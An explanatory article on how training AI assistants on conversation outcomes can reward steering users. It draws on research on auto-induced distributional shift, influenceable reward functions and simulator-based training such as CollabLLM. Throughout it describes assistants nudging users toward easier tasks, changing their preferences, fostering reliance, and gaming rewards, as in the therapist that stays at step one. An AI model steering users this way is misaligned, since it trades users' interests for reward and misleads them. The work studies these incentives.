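# How training on conversation outcomes can teach AI assistants to steer their users

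## Training on how a conversation turns out, and what steering the user means

AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on language models, programs that learn from a very large amount of text to predict how a text continues. After this first stage of training, a model asked for the capital of France may continue with more questions about capitals instead of answering. Developers therefore add a second stage, post-training, in which they show the model good answers and then score the answers it writes itself. For most of the history of chat assistants, they scored single replies. Developers and researchers now also score how a whole conversation or task ends, for instance by whether the code ran, whether the user was satisfied or whether the user kept the result. These scores are called outcome rewards.

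Outcome rewards depend on the user as well as on the assistant. If a user settles for an easier version of the task, the score can go up even though the assistant hasn't improved. Training for a high score might then teach an assistant to bring about such changes in users, which would be a form of steering. Separate evidence is needed to show that training rewards steering, that it has produced assistants that steer, and that steering has left users worse off, since each claim can be true without the next.

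### Reinforcement learning, one reply at a time

The scoring stage uses reinforcement learning, a family of methods for learning by trial and error. Lambert's textbook on post-training, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), illustrates this with a thermostat that isn't given a rule for when to run the heater. It starts by switching the heater on and off at random, gets a point whenever the room is within two degrees of the target, and gradually settles on the switching pattern that earns points.

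With a language model the loop is much the same. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), which the company published after withdrawing an overly flattering version of ChatGPT, describes it in roughly these steps:

1. The model receives a prompt and writes several responses.
2. The training system rates the responses.
3. An update to the model makes the higher-rated responses more likely in future and the lower-rated ones less likely.

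Repeating this over many prompts strengthens whatever features of the replies went along with high ratings, including ones nobody considered when designing the ratings.

In the classic method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of replies, and a second model, called the reward model, learns to predict which one they would prefer. Its predictions then serve as the ratings. For mathematics and code, a program can often check the answer directly. Because a reward model only approximates what people want, developers usually also penalise the model being trained on these ratings for moving too far from where it started.

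The thermostat's action changes the temperature it measures next, but standard RLHF has no such feedback. As Lambert points out, a prompt usually comes from a dataset, the model answers it, the answer gets a score, and the episode ends, so the reply has no effect on the next prompt. The horizon, meaning how far ahead the consequences of a reply count towards its score, is a single step.

### Scoring the whole conversation

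In multi-turn training, a reply's score depends partly on what happens in later turns. The user in those turns can be a real person, but in research it is more often a user simulator, a language model that plays the user.

*Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (Suh, Raj and colleagues, 2026) describes a fairly typical recipe. The simulated user has a goal that is hidden from the assistant, such as getting a text rewritten concisely. The two exchange up to five turns each. Two judge models, which are given the goal, then score the whole conversation from 0 to 10, and the average is the reward. *MIMESIS* (2026) describes how a similar system then updates the assistant. For each task, the system samples a group of complete conversations, compares their rewards, and makes the assistant's replies from the better conversations more likely. The update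 excludes the simulated user's words, because the aim is not to teach the assistant to write them, but they remain in the history that the assistant responds to.

How much the later turns should count is a design choice. In one of the schemes that Qian, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *UserRL*, tested, the credit for a turn is its own reward plus all the later ones, each shrunk by a factor γ (between 0 and 1) for every turn of delay:

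credit for the first turn = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

To see the effect of γ, suppose a user asks an assistant to shorten a report but doesn't say how long it should be or who will read it. Cutting the report immediately earns a reward of 0.6, and fixing it after the user complains earns another 0.1. Asking about the length and the reader first earns nothing, but the next reply earns 0.9. With γ at 0, only the immediate reply counts, so cutting scores higher, 0.6 to 0. With γ at 0.9, asking scores higher, 0.81 to 0.69. The two options score the same when γ is 0.75, and asking scores higher above that.

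Suh and colleagues describe the user in this kind of training as the environment's "transition function", which determines what situation comes next. The user takes the place of the room in the thermostat example. A reply can earn a higher score by improving the report or by changing what the user does or asks for next.

### Outcome rewards in use

Task completion is the easiest outcome to check, and research systems rely on it heavily. In one of UserRL's eight training environments, the assistant must fulfil a simulated customer's request by talking to the customer and using software tools.

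Satisfaction is vaguer. A judge model can estimate it, or real users can report it. OpenAI describes an additional reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. Each rating applies to one reply, so this is not strictly multi-turn training, although a user may well have the whole conversation in mind when giving it.

Companies that make programming tools can track what happens to the work afterwards. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues explain in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* how Cursor trains its coding model, Composer, on the responses of its actual users. Among other improvements, they report that the model's edits persisted in users' code more often and that users sent dissatisfied follow-ups less often.

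Return visits have the most obvious commercial value of any outcome, but there is less evidence that developers train on them directly. According to Khaleej Times' *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, OpenAI tested candidate versions of a 2025 update on live users, and the standout version made users more likely to come back daily. OpenAI was using return visits to help choose between finished models. Chai Research, which runs a platform for social chatbots, came closer to using engagement as a training reward. In *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023) trained a reward model on signals from user interactions and used it to reject low-scoring candidate replies before the user saw them. Conversations became up to 70% longer, and retention rose by more than 30%. The filter didn't change the chatbot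 itself, but it shifted the replies users saw in the same direction that training would have.

The public does not know how much weight such rewards carry in the largest assistants. Lambert notes that the makers of the leading models have not released full details of their training.

### Why developers want longer horizons

The case for multi-turn training starts from the fact that people often make vague requests. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban and Hayashi (2025) measured how much worse models perform when instructions arrive gradually. They split complete test problems into fragments, which a simulated user revealed one per turn. For example, a math problem about making snowballs began with only the question of how long it would take Jay to be ready for the fight. Later turns gave the rates at which he made snowballs and they melted. Across 15 models and six kinds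 of task, average performance fell from 90% with the full instructions to 65% with the fragments. The models tended to guess missing details, offer a full solution too early, and then stick to it. Laban and Hayashi think the true loss is probably larger, because real users are less orderly than the simulated ones.

Scoring one reply at a time may be part of the cause. Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024), in *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, suggest that raters who see only the next reply prefer a complete answer that presumes too much to a clarifying question. They did not test this conjecture on raters, but they did test a remedy. For ambiguous questions, such as one about "football" that could refer to either of two sports, they simulated the user's answer to a clarifying question and the assistant's next reply. They labelled the clarifying question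 good or bad by whether that reply gave the user the expected answer. Ties went to the direct answer, to discourage needless questions. Models trained on these labels scored 4 to 5% better on F1, a measure of how well their answers matched the ones that users with different interpretations wanted. Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *COLLABLLM*, make the same diagnosis of single-reply rewards and build a broader training method on it.

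The problem persists despite these early remedies, though it now varies between models. *Let Me Clarify* (2026) still describes clarifying behaviour as rare in practice. *LHAW* (2026) tested agents on long tasks with missing details. Among the trials in which the agent asked anything, GPT-5.2 asked more than it needed to in 38%, and Google's Gemini models asked too little in 31%.

Training with a longer horizon can help real people if the simulated user is realistic enough. Suh and colleagues had 283 participants compare assistants. An assistant trained against a model that merely role-played a user won 51% of comparisons with the untrained assistant, which was not a detectable gain. One trained against a simulator that had learned from real users' messages won 58%. On a separate benchmark, this second assistant became clearer and more specific, but its numerical accuracy and the correctness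 of its code did not change significantly. It had mostly learned how to deal with users, which is the skill developers wanted and also the skill an assistant would use to steer them.

### What counts as steering

Steering means changing a user's choices, how they frame their task, or how much they rely on the assistant, in a way that raises the assistant's reward, whether or not the user benefits. An assistant can steer users without planning or intending to, as long as training favoured replies with this effect.

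- **Choices.** A woman cannot decide between a walking holiday and a beach resort. The assistant is good at booking hotels and poor at piecing together rural buses. It dwells on the resort's attractions, she picks the resort, and the booking goes through without a hitch.
- **Task framing**, or what the two of them take the task to be and what counts as finishing it. A shopkeeper wants to know why sales fell in the spring. The assistant proposes a month-by-month summary of the figures, produces a tidy one, and the shopkeeper marks the job as done. Nobody has found out why sales fell.
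- **Reliance.** A tenant who used to write his own letters to the landlord lets the assistant draft one. It never explains what made the letter work, offers to handle the next one too, and after a year he no longer writes any himself.

Adapting to the user is the opposite of steering. When an assistant learns that somebody likes short answers and shortens them, its behaviour changes and the person's wishes stay the same. Most clarifying questions are also a form of adapting, since the user already knew which football they meant. But a question can also steer. If the assistant asks somebody who wanted an argument to choose between a table and a bulleted list, they may end up with a list. UserRL shows that the same training methods can be used for both adapting and steering. In one of its environments, the assistant asks questions to uncover what the simulated user wants. In another, it argues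 against the simulated user's position, and completion depends on a change in the user's attitude.

It is harder to say what counts as steering when the user has no settled preferences. *Beyond expert users* (2026) argues that assistants should help such users form preferences, not just draw out existing ones. For example, someone buying a first camera cannot say how much sensor size matters to them. None of the models in the paper's tests volunteered explanations of technical features or recovered more than 54% of what the user's preferences should have contained. A good explanation would have changed what the buyer wanted, probably for the better.

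Tutoring is perhaps the clearest case of steering that helps. A student asks for the answer to an equation, and the tutor gets her to try the first step instead. Her task has changed from finishing the homework to learning the method. If the tutor's reward came from an exam a month later, that redirection would raise it, so it fits the definition of steering exactly, and few people would object. If the reward came from a satisfaction button that evening, training might favour handing over the answer. Calling something steering therefore doesn't imply that it is good or bad. Judging that requires evidence of what the user gained or lost, and an outcome reward includes that evidence only if somebody has arranged to measure it.

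### Robots that learned to move their partners

AI systems had learned to steer other agents before today's chat assistants existed. In *Learning Latent Representations to Influence Multi-Agent Interaction*, Xie, Losey and colleagues (2020) trained a robot arm to block air hockey shots from a second arm, which always aimed away from the spot where the first had last blocked. The blocker learned to predict how the striker's strategy would change in response to its own play, and it received a bonus for blocks on the left. When the training counted only the current round's reward, the striker's shots stayed evenly spread over left, middle and right. When it counted rewards across rounds, the blocker got the striker to shoot left 41% of the time. The maximum possible was 50%, because the striker never aimed at the same place twice in a row. The reward had no term for influencing the striker;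 counting rewards across rounds was enough to produce the steering. This did not carry over to human players, because the blocker had learned to stop the puck with the edges of its paddle, which failed against their less precise shots.

A year later, Wang, Shih and colleagues (2021) deliberately rewarded influence in *Influencing Towards Stable Multi-Agent Interactions*. Their agent's reward was a weighted mix of two scores, one for the task and one for keeping its partner's strategy the same from round to round. They reasoned that a predictable partner is easier to learn to work with. In a driving simulation, a fast car had to overtake a slow one with a hazard ahead in the middle lane. If the fast car moved left early enough, the slow driver would keep to the right in the next round; otherwise the slow driver would cut into whichever lane the fast car had last used. Only the agent with the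 added reward learned to avoid every collision, which it did by getting the slow driver to repeat the same behavior each round. The slow driver avoided the crashes too, so both gained from the steering. But the researchers had written the slow driver's responses themselves, and a human driver might not have settled into a habit so readily.

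## Why a reward for outcomes can pay for changing the user

Suppose a user asks an assistant for a custom script to sort their invoices. The assistant completes scripts like this 40% of the time, and a finished one is worth 10 to the user. It can also suggest a standard template, which it completes 90% of the time. A finished template is worth only 3 because it does less of what the user needs. An unfinished script or template is worth nothing. When the assistant suggests the template, 70% of users agree and the rest insist on the script.

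An assistant that goes straight to the script completes 40% of its jobs, and its users get 4 on average (0.4 × 10). Suggesting the template first changes both figures:

completion rate = (0.7 × 0.9) + (0.3 × 0.4) = 0.75

average value to the user = (0.7 × 0.9 × 3) + (0.3 × 0.4 × 10) = 3.09

If each completed job earns one point of reward, the reward nearly doubles, while users lose almost a quarter of the value they were getting.

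Now suppose the template is worth 5. The completion rate is still 0.75, but the average value to the user rises to 4.35, so the same suggestion now helps. The suggestion breaks even when the template is worth about 4.44, because a 90% chance of 4.44 is as good as a 40% chance of 10. It counts as steering whether the template is worth more or less than that, and the reward stays the same because it doesn't depend on what the template is worth to the user.

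The gain in reward is the share of users who accept the template times the gap between the two completion rates, or 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.35. If the assistant gets better at scripts, the gap narrows, but a user who gives up the script loses more. Suppose it now completes 85% of scripts and the template is worth 3 points. Suggesting the template then raises the completion rate by less than 0.04 and lowers the value the average user gets by about 4 points.

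Training can reinforce the suggestion without any intention on the model's part. Suppose the assistant happens to suggest the template in 10 of 100 practice conversations. On average, 7.5 of those 10 end in a completed job, as do 36 of the other 90. The suggestion therefore appears in about 17% of the successful conversations and 4% of the failed ones, so the update makes it more likely without using any estimate of what the user wanted.

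The horizon matters because the suggestion itself completes nothing. If it takes up a turn, its reward is multiplied by γ. Attempting the script gives a reward of 0.40 immediately and suggesting the template gives 0.75γ, so the suggestion gives a higher reward only when γ is above about 0.53.

### Systems that change their own inputs

The assistant in this example scores better partly because its users now ask for something easier. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) studied the general form of this problem in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*. A machine learning system's behaviour can change the data it meets next, though designers often assume it doesn't. For example, a news recommender scored on how accurately it predicts clicks can improve its score by predicting better, or by changing who visits the site and what they like until their clicks are easier to predict.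 Krueger and colleagues call this auto-induced distributional shift, meaning a change in a system's inputs caused by its own behaviour. Such a shift isn't always bad. A good collision warning makes collisions rarer, which changes its own data as its designers hoped.

They also distinguish three things that people often conflate when they talk about incentives. An incentive is present if a behaviour would raise the score. It is revealed to a learning system if the system would learn the behaviour more often than chance, given enough capacity and experience; otherwise it is hidden. The system pursues the incentive if it behaves that way. An incentive can stay hidden for years until a seemingly harmless change to the training method reveals it.

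Myopic training, which gives a step no credit for its later effects, ought to hide any incentive to change future inputs. To check, Krueger and colleagues built a "unit test", a problem small enough that a system would almost certainly pursue any incentive revealed to it. An agent plays a prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move. Defecting earns half a point more than cooperating in the current round but lowers the next round's reward by a full point, so an agent that looks ahead should cooperate and a myopic one should defect. An agent passes the test by defecting, because cooperating means giving up reward now to improve the conditions it will face later.

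Ordinary myopic agents almost always passed. The researchers then added population-based training, a form of meta-learning, in which one learning process adjusts another. Many agents learn side by side, and at intervals copies of agents from the best-scoring fifth replace the worst-scoring fifth. The rewards stayed the same and each agent was still myopic, but in large populations the agents often learned to cooperate. Krueger and colleagues suggest two reasons. First, the copying step selects over a longer period than each agent's own training does. Second, an agent that cooperates now has probably just cooperated, so cooperation and good scores tend to occur together. This link between cooperation and good scores could affect learning even without meta-learning. Q-learning, a standard method that estimates how much reward each action brings, mostly cooperated in 10 of 30 runs, though only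 from a specially chosen starting point.

Chat assistants can go through a similar two-level process. A company might train each version one reply at a time and then use return visits to help decide which version to keep, as OpenAI did. This choice can favour effects on users that the training didn't account for.

The researchers' remedy, context swapping, rotates the agents through parallel copies of the environment, so that when an agent improves its future conditions, another agent gets the benefit. This reduced cooperation to near the level of ordinary myopic training, although cooperation still reached 20% in some small populations with very frequent copying.

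Context swapping did not work in a larger simulation of news recommendation. There, showing an article to one of ten types of user increased that type's interest in similar articles, and users who liked what they saw became more likely to return. Population-based training made the recommenders more accurate, but it also changed the mix of users faster and moved their interests further. Krueger and colleagues think context swapping was unsuitable because the user populations drifted apart, so what suited one no longer suited another. They had written the users' responses into the simulation, so the result is weak evidence of how easily real readers change, but it shows that the amount of change can depend on the training method even when recommenders are scored the same way.

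### When the user's standards can change

In the script example, the value of each product to the user is fixed, but an assistant might also change the standards by which the user judges the result. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) offers a mathematical framework for this case. Researchers usually describe a reinforcement learning problem as a Markov decision process, with a set of situations, a set of actions, a rule for how actions lead from one situation to the next, and one reward function that scores every step. Carroll and colleagues add the person's cognitive state, written θ, which includes their preferences, beliefs, moods and anything else that affects how they judge the assistant's actions. Each θ has its own reward function, R_θ, and the assistant's actions can change θ as well as the outside world. They call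 the result a dynamic reward Markov decision process.

The main example is Bob, whom an AI system can expose to conspiracy theories. In his natural state, Bob gives each exposure a score of −100. Exposure turns him into a conspiracy theorist, who gives further exposures a score of +100. If the system's reward is the sum of the scores Bob gives at the time of each exposure, the total returns to zero after the second exposure and is positive from the third. Over any horizon longer than two steps, the system maximizes its reward by exposing him every time.

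The argument that converting Bob is right if he really does gain 100 at each later step assumes that a person's scores can be added up over time and compared between their earlier and later selves. Carroll and colleagues point out that philosophers dispute both assumptions. They also construct a case in which the person prefers to be left alone in both of two states of mind, yet the reward still favours influence. In the first state, the person gives 5 points when the system leaves them alone and 0 when it influences them. In the second, they rate more generously and give 25 and 20. Influencing the person puts them in the second state, so the system gets about 20 points a step, compared with 5 for leaving them alone.

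Carroll and colleagues judge whether a system has influenced someone by comparing how θ develops under the system's policy with how it would have developed if the system had done nothing. An objective creates an incentive for influence if every policy that maximises it makes θ develop differently from that baseline. This definition includes side effects, so even an objective that rewards only random behaviour would create this incentive if random behaviour happened to change people.

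### Eight objectives and their costs

If a person's standards can change, a designer has to decide which standards should count. Carroll and colleagues compare eight answers, using Bob's case and several other small examples. In one, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would be miserable as one. In another, a recommender's clickbait attracts clicks now but loses the user's trust later.

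| Objective | What counts | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person's standards at each step | Rewards converting Bob |
| Final reward | Their standards at the end | Rewards converting Bob even over a single step |
| Initial reward | Their standards at the start | Can stop people changing their minds, and pushes Derek into poetry |
| Natural shifts reward | The standards they would have had without the system | Also pushes Derek into poetry, and gives up on helping people improve their standards |
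| Constrained real-time reward | Their standards at each step, with all influence on them forbidden | Often leaves the system little to do |
| Myopic reward | Their current standards, with no credit for later steps | Rewards clickbait and limits what the system can do |
| Privileged reward | One set of standards chosen as correct | Somebody has to choose it, and pursuing it can still change the person |
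| ParetoUD | Every standard they could come to hold, each of which must rate the system at least as good as inaction | Often only inaction qualifies |

Only the constrained objective rules out influence altogether. Carroll and colleagues' own proposal, ParetoUD, allows influence that is acceptable by all the person's possible standards. For instance, someone stuck between becoming a cook and becoming a teacher might, in every state of mind, consider staying stuck the worst outcome. The system could then encourage either career. Where the standards conflict more sharply, as Bob's do, the system can do nothing.

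The other six objectives can all reward influence, including some that look designed to prevent it. For example, judging everything by Derek's initial standards can still reward changing him, because those standards give a high score to a life of poetry, and that life changes him into someone who hates it.

These trade-offs are hard to avoid because the same mathematics can describe influence that people welcome and influence they would object to. Carroll and colleagues retell Bob's story, with the same structure, using an AI personal trainer that can nudge a tired person until they feel energised. Many readers will now want the system to intervene. As with the templates worth 3 and 5, the problem as stated leaves out the information that separates the good case from the bad one. Each of the eight objectives compared fails somewhere, though this does not prove that a better one cannot exist.

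Different forms of multi-turn training resemble different rows of the table. If a user rates every reply and training maximises the total, the objective is close to real-time reward. If the user rates the whole conversation when it ends, the objective is close to final reward, which Carroll and colleagues consider even more open to influence because the person's earlier standards no longer count at all. Suh and colleagues use judge models to score the conversation against a goal set in advance, which seems closer to initial reward. This gives the assistant less reason to change the user's goal, but it would also penalise an assistant whose user had learned something and sensibly changed their mind.

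### Why the best horizon is hard to choose

A longer horizon can make influence worthwhile. Carroll and colleagues prove this for a simple class of problems. In these problems, a person has two possible standards and can switch from the first to the second but not back, and nothing happens by chance. If the average reward per step available after the switch is higher than the best average available without it, then every optimal policy over a long enough horizon will cause the switch. The system loses reward once by causing the switch but gains reward at every later step, so the total gain eventually exceeds the loss, however large the loss was. The theorem applies to real-time reward and optimal policies, and does not cover how quickly an actual training run would find such a policy.

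A shorter horizon can cause trouble too. With a horizon of one step, clickbait raises the recommender's score because the later loss of trust isn't counted. Carroll and colleagues report that YouTube explored longer horizons partly to avoid this. In one of their constructed cases, leaving the person alone earns 1 point per step. Influencing them loses 10 points in each of the first two steps, then earns 9, 8, 7 and so on, falling by one each step. Influence is the better policy only for horizons of 6 to 15 steps, so extending the horizon from 5 steps to 10 would create an incentive to influence the person, and extending it from 10 to 20 would remove that incentive.

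An assistant may be able to influence users in several ways, each rewarded over its own range of horizons. Training with a horizon long enough to discourage clickbait might still reward getting users addicted.

### Whether training would find the behaviour

Reinforcement learning can strengthen only what a model already does at least occasionally. A model may therefore never pursue an incentive because it never tries the behaviour that would be rewarded. This is a good reason to doubt that training will produce elaborate manipulation. If a scheme needed five moves and the model made each with a probability of 2%, independently of the others, the whole scheme would occur about three times in a billion conversations. Carroll and colleagues add that influence cannot occur during training if it takes more steps than an episode allows.

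The objection is much weaker against the template, because suggesting an easier alternative is normal for an assistant and often helpful. If a model does it in 2% of conversations and the system samples eight conversations per task, about 15% of tasks will include at least one example for the update to reinforce.

Other ways of raising the reward may compete with changing the user. Krueger and colleagues note that a stronger incentive can dominate a revealed one, and an assistant could complete more jobs by getting better at scripts. But that might take a lot of training, while the suggestion takes one sentence. In their news simulation, population-based training increased the shift in users only when the recommender was more than 60% accurate, and it reduced the shift when the recommender was less accurate. If that pattern carries over to assistants, more capable models would be more likely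 to find such incentives, but the recommender was a very small network with simulated readers.

### The length of training runs

Developers do not train assistants on years of a user's life. On the 80,000 Hours podcast in June 2026, Rohin Shah, who leads AGI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind but was speaking for himself, said that developers might run reinforcement learning "over a week or a month at most". He expects a model trained this way to take any opportunity it finds to score highly within that period. He does not expect it to develop the much longer-term ambitions that would lead it to seek power over the world, although he said he knew of no argument ruling out that kind of generalisation.

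Shah was talking about catastrophic misalignment, for which a month is short, but it is plenty of time to steer a user. The assistant can propose the template, get the user's agreement and finish the job within one conversation, so this is among the behaviours Shah expects models to learn. His argument applies better to influence that builds up slowly, such as a tenant's gradual loss of the habit of writing his own letters. But if training ends before slow effects appear, it also misses slow harms. For example, a user might discover in the spring that the template mishandles tax, months after giving the assistant its reward.

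A system's horizon can also be longer than its training episodes. Carroll and colleagues consider a recommender that picks each video by predicting how long the user's whole session will last. Although it picks one video at a time, its predictions cover what happens afterwards. They show that repeatedly retraining the predictor on the latest version's results can converge on the same policy as long-horizon reinforcement learning, if the predictions are accurate enough. They caution that accurate predictions are hard to get and that real systems are messier. Still, an assistant trained on short conversations could have a horizon of months if each conversation was scored by whether the user renewed their subscription.

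### Users who push back

Users can also refuse the template, complain or leave, and a system trained on their behaviour will adapt to that too. Shirali (2025), in *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences*, works out when this is enough to align the system with the user. In his model, a user's deliberate side decides whether to open an item, and their impulsive side decides how long they stay. Users first commit to a strategy, and the algorithm then responds in the way that maximises the time they spend.

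Suppose a tempting item holds a user for 30 minutes and a more rewarding one for 10. As long as the user always opens both, the algorithm does better by offering the tempting one. To change that, the user has to open the tempting item less than a third of the time. Until the algorithm adjusts, each refusal means giving up the item's value and getting nothing in return. Shirali finds that each type of user has a critical horizon. Users who look far enough ahead can align the algorithm with their interests, while the rest end up serving its objective, even though they moved first.

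The required foresight can be considerable, and other users can make it harder to achieve because the algorithm's default behaviour depends on everyone's tastes. A signal that takes a little effort, such as an extra click to show disapproval, can greatly reduce the foresight needed. Shirali also applies the idea to chatbots. An engineer who wants a quick answer has different interests from a student who benefits from a long conversation, and a therapy chatbot may keep people talking by affirming them when they would make more progress if it responded differently.

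How users resist matters in the script example too. Suppose γ is 0.9, so that the time taken by the suggestion slightly reduces the reward. If users who refuse the template still get the script attempt, suggesting the template raises the expected reward as long as at least about 9% of users accept it. If everyone who refuses leaves, at least 49% have to accept. Users therefore reduce the incentive to suggest the template a good deal by leaving, but barely at all by politely refusing. However, leaving is hard for someone who needs the script, and it mostly benefits later users.

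Shirali's model also assumes that users know what they want and that their interests stay the same throughout a session. It therefore describes how users resist an assistant that offers something they don't want, but not how an assistant might change what they want.

### A new route to the same goal

Perhaps the user only wanted their invoices in order and didn't care about the script. If the template achieves that, the assistant has changed how the user reaches their goal, but not the goal itself. Good human advisers often do this. Carroll and colleagues are sympathetic to this distinction, and think it would be strange to say that someone's reward function had changed when the person had only learned a new fact. But they say that, in practice, current methods of learning what people want don't separate preferences from beliefs and passing moods.

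*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) shows why the distinction matters with the example of Alice, who chooses vegetables over ice cream. She may prefer the taste, or she may dislike vegetables and eat them for her health. In the first case an assistant should cook more vegetables, and in the second it should look for healthier ice cream. Common methods of learning from choices can't tell these cases apart, because they treat Alice's choice as evidence of what she enjoys now when it may reflect what she expects to gain later.

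Even a small confusion of this kind can have severe effects. In Marklund and colleagues' main example, an agent has to pass through an unpleasant halfway stage, worth −1, to reach a valuable goal, then wait a long time before trying again. If the goal is worth 100 and a full cycle takes about 100 steps, pursuing the goal earns roughly 1 point per step. But if the reward function mistakenly gives 5 points for being at the halfway stage, the agent earns more by staying there permanently, even though its true result is then −1 at every step, the worst possible.

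Marklund and colleagues imagine the same problem in an AI therapist for obsessive-compulsive disorder. Treatment starts by asking the patient to resist a compulsion for a minute, then gradually increases the time. A reward learned from therapists' transcripts might give credit for each short success. A cured patient stops coming and produces no more reward, so the best-scoring policy could be to repeat the one-minute exercise indefinitely. The therapist is hypothetical, and the mathematical result covers only their simple example. But they also cite earlier work in which a game-playing agent, trained on a learned reward, climbed a ladder towards its goal and stayed on the top rung.

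Completing a task is usually also a means to an end. A user wants the template finished because of what it will do for them, but a completion reward reinforces finishing it whether or not it ends up helping them. The objection is right that changing the means can be harmless or helpful, but the reward doesn't distinguish those changes from harmful ones.

The user could supply that check if the assistant were frank about the odds. Suppose half of all users value the template at 3 and half at 5, and the assistant tells them that it will probably fail at the script and probably succeed with the template. If they choose in their own interest, those who value the template at 5 accept it and the others keep the script. The completion rate is 0.65, and the average value to users is 4.25. An assistant that talks 70% of each group into the template reaches a completion rate of 0.75 but delivers an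 average value of only 3.72. It therefore gets a higher completion reward than the frank assistant, even though its users do worse.

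## CollabLLM and LOGIGEN: assistants trained against simulated users

When a simulator plays the user, the designers decide what the user wants and how much resistance the assistant meets. CollabLLM and LOGIGEN show how much depends on these decisions. CollabLLM is an assistant for writing, coding and maths that learned from simulated users with fixed goals, and part of its reward was a rating of how engaging the conversation was. LOGIGEN trains customer service agents with a reward that depends on the contents of a database. Their published designs are detailed enough to work out which kinds of influence on the user would raise the reward, though neither project set out to study steering.

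### How CollabLLM scores a reply

Wu and colleagues wanted an assistant that finds out what the user needs before doing the work, so they score each reply by the conversations it is likely to lead to. They call this the multiturn-aware reward. For a reply m, given after a conversation h with a user whose goal is g, it is

reward for m = average of R(h + m + future turns, g)

Running every possible conversation to its end would cost too much. The system instead samples three continuations, looks at most two turns ahead, and averages their scores. GPT-4o-mini, an OpenAI model with instructions to act as a user, supplies the user's side. The score for each sampled conversation is

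R = task score − min(λ × number of tokens, 1) + interactivity

- The task score compares the final product with a reference solution. For documents it is BLEU, which measures how many words and phrases a text shares with a reference text. For code it is the share of tests passed, and for maths it is whether the answer is correct.
- The token penalty charges for the text that the user has to read and write, counted in tokens (words or pieces of words). For code and maths λ is 0.0005, so 1,000 tokens cost half a point. Documents need more text, so there λ is 0.0001. The penalty never exceeds 1.
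- Interactivity is a judge model's rating, from 0 to 1, of how engaging the assistant was and how well it understood the user's needs.

One example from CollabLLM shows what looking ahead adds. A user asks for a function that splits a text file into words, without giving the details. Without asking for them, the untrained assistant immediately writes a function that also converts the text to lower case and removes common words. The simulated user objects, and the corrected code still fails. CollabLLM asks about the details first, and its final code passes every test. A judge that rated only the immediate replies for helpfulness scored the untrained assistant's code higher than CollabLLM's question. The task score alone was zero for both replies, because the code was wrong and the question contained no code. The multiturn-aware reward was much higher for the question, because the sampled continuations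 of the conversation included the correct code that followed.

### What the training improved

Wu and colleagues used these rewards to fine-tune Llama-3.1-8B, a fairly small open model. The table shows results for whichever of their four training methods had the highest interactivity scores. This method compares replies to the same message and adjusts the model towards the one with the higher reward. For comparison, the table also includes the model before fine-tuning, both with and without a prompt telling it to be proactive. All scores are out of 100 and come from conversations with simulated users.

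| | Untrained | Prompted | CollabLLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documents: overlap with the target article | 32.2 | 35.0 | 36.8 |
| Documents: interactivity | 46.0 | 62.0 | 92.0 |
| Code: tests passed | 9.3 | 11.0 | 13.0 |
| Code: interactivity | 22.0 | 33.7 | 52.0 |
| Maths: correct answers | 11.0 | 12.5 | 16.5 |
| Maths: interactivity | 44.0 | 46.0 | 60.0 |

Wu and colleagues report average improvements of 18.5% in task performance and 46.3% in interactivity. These are relative figures, so the four extra percentage points in maths count as a 32% gain. Conversations also became about 13% shorter. Interactivity rose the most, but it was part of the reward, so its rise shows that the training worked as intended and is weaker evidence that the conversations became more useful.

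### A fixed goal and a score without one

The task score does not reward an assistant for changing the user's goal. In the document task, the simulator receives a published article that represents what the user would be happy with, then asks for it in vague terms. Suppose the article is a personal essay about grief and the assistant is better at writing lists of tips. If the assistant talks the simulated user into a list, the result will share fewer words with the essay and the task score will fall. Similarly, an assistant that swapped the invoice script for a template would fail tests written for the script.

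The interactivity rating is not tied to a correct answer. The judge sees the correct answer because it also rates accuracy, but its instructions are to keep the two ratings separate. The top interactivity rating goes to an assistant that is very engaging and asks all the relevant questions.

In this example, the interactivity scores are close to those of the untrained and trained models on code, and the other figures are invented. Suppose that writing the code immediately leads to a correct function in one of the three sampled futures, takes 1,000 tokens, and scores 0.2 for interactivity. Asking a question first leads to a correct function in two of the three, takes 800 tokens, and scores 0.5.

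code immediately = 0.33 − 0.5 + 0.2 = 0.03

question first = 0.67 − 0.4 + 0.5 = 0.77

The question should get the higher score here because it makes the code better. But it would still score higher, 0.10 to 0.03, even if none of the three simulated continuations produced a correct function.

The published formula gives the three parts equal weight. If training did the same, interactivity probably had a large influence on it. In the document task, CollabLLM scored 0.30 higher than the prompted model on interactivity, which was measured from 0 to 1, but only 0.018 higher on overlap with the target article.

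Some evidence suggests that the assistant learned to ask too many questions. Wu and colleagues took a version trained only on code and asked it questions about short stories, some of them ambiguous. It asked for clarification on 53% of the ambiguous questions, up from 16% for the untrained model. It also asked for clarification on 28% of the clear questions, where it didn't need any, up from about 10%. The interactivity score or the simulator might explain this. The simulator had instructions to be vague early in the conversation, so during training the assistant nearly always had something to clarify.

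Needless questions waste users' time, but suggestions are more likely to change what users want. In one published example, CollabLLM asks about the tone of a text and suggests adding anecdotes. A simulated user that already has the finished article can judge the suggestion against it, but a person with only a rough idea may accept it and end up writing something different, perhaps better. The assistant's system prompt also favours multiple-choice answers and specific suggestions because they help the user reply quickly, but they also make it easier to settle for one of the options offered.

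CollabLLM could therefore earn little reward in training by trying to change a user's goal. But its simulated users all had fixed goals, so the reward did not measure how its suggestions affect people whose goals can change.

Rewarding an assistant for changing a simulated user's mind can teach it to do so. In Qian and colleagues' persuasion environment, their smaller model scored 0.40 before any training and between 0.45 and 0.58 afterwards, depending on how they calculated the rewards. The test had only 42 cases, and the model had also learned from examples of successful conversations, so reinforcement learning may not account for all of the improvement.

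### The study with 201 writers

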